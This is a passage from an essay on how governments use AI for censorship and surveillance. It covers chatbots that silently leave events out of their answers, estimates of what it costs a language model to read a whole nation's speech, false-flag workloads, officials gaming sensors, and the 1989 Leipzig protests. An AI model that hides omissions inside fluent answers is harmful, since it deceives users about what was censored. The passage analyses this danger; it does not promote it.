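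AI can also hide the censorship itself, a danger Fergus Ryan discusses in IPS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). A user may never suspect that a chatbot has left an event out of a fluent answer, whereas someone who finds that a post about the event has disappeared at least knows that a censor objected to it.

The largest change is in the cost of analysing what people say. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 citizens, but they could listen to only a small part of what people said. An adult speaks roughly 16,000 words a day. For China's 1.4 billion people, that is about 30 trillion tokens a day. Some small language models in 2025 were priced at ten cents per million tokens read. At that price, a government could have a model read everything said in China for about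 three million dollars a day, or less than a dollar per person a year. Reading is therefore no longer the obstacle, although this estimate excludes the cost of microphones and transcription.

Acting on the results still takes a lot of work. If a system monitors 13 million people and wrongly flags one in a thousand each week, the police have 13,000 innocent people to investigate every week. This requires many investigators, unless the government is willing to detain people on the strength of the alert alone. Automated monitoring therefore helps governments most when they care least about mistakes.

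AI doesn't guarantee honest reports either. The officials who look after sensors may have bonuses that depend on the readings. In 2016 environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. AI may catch crude tricks like this by comparing readings from nearby monitors. It helps less when people change their behaviour because they know that machines are monitoring them, since the ruler then learns what they think is safe to say. Censorship makes this worse because it removes complaints that the central government could use, such as those about a corrupt mayor.

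A government that watches its people from the centre also needs people who will obey it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The Stasi had known for weeks that the protests were growing, and thousands of police and soldiers stood ready. The acting local party chief could not get a clear answer from Berlin and ordered his forces to hold back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime might have been saved that night if it had had weapons that needed no human consent, but more information would not have saved it.
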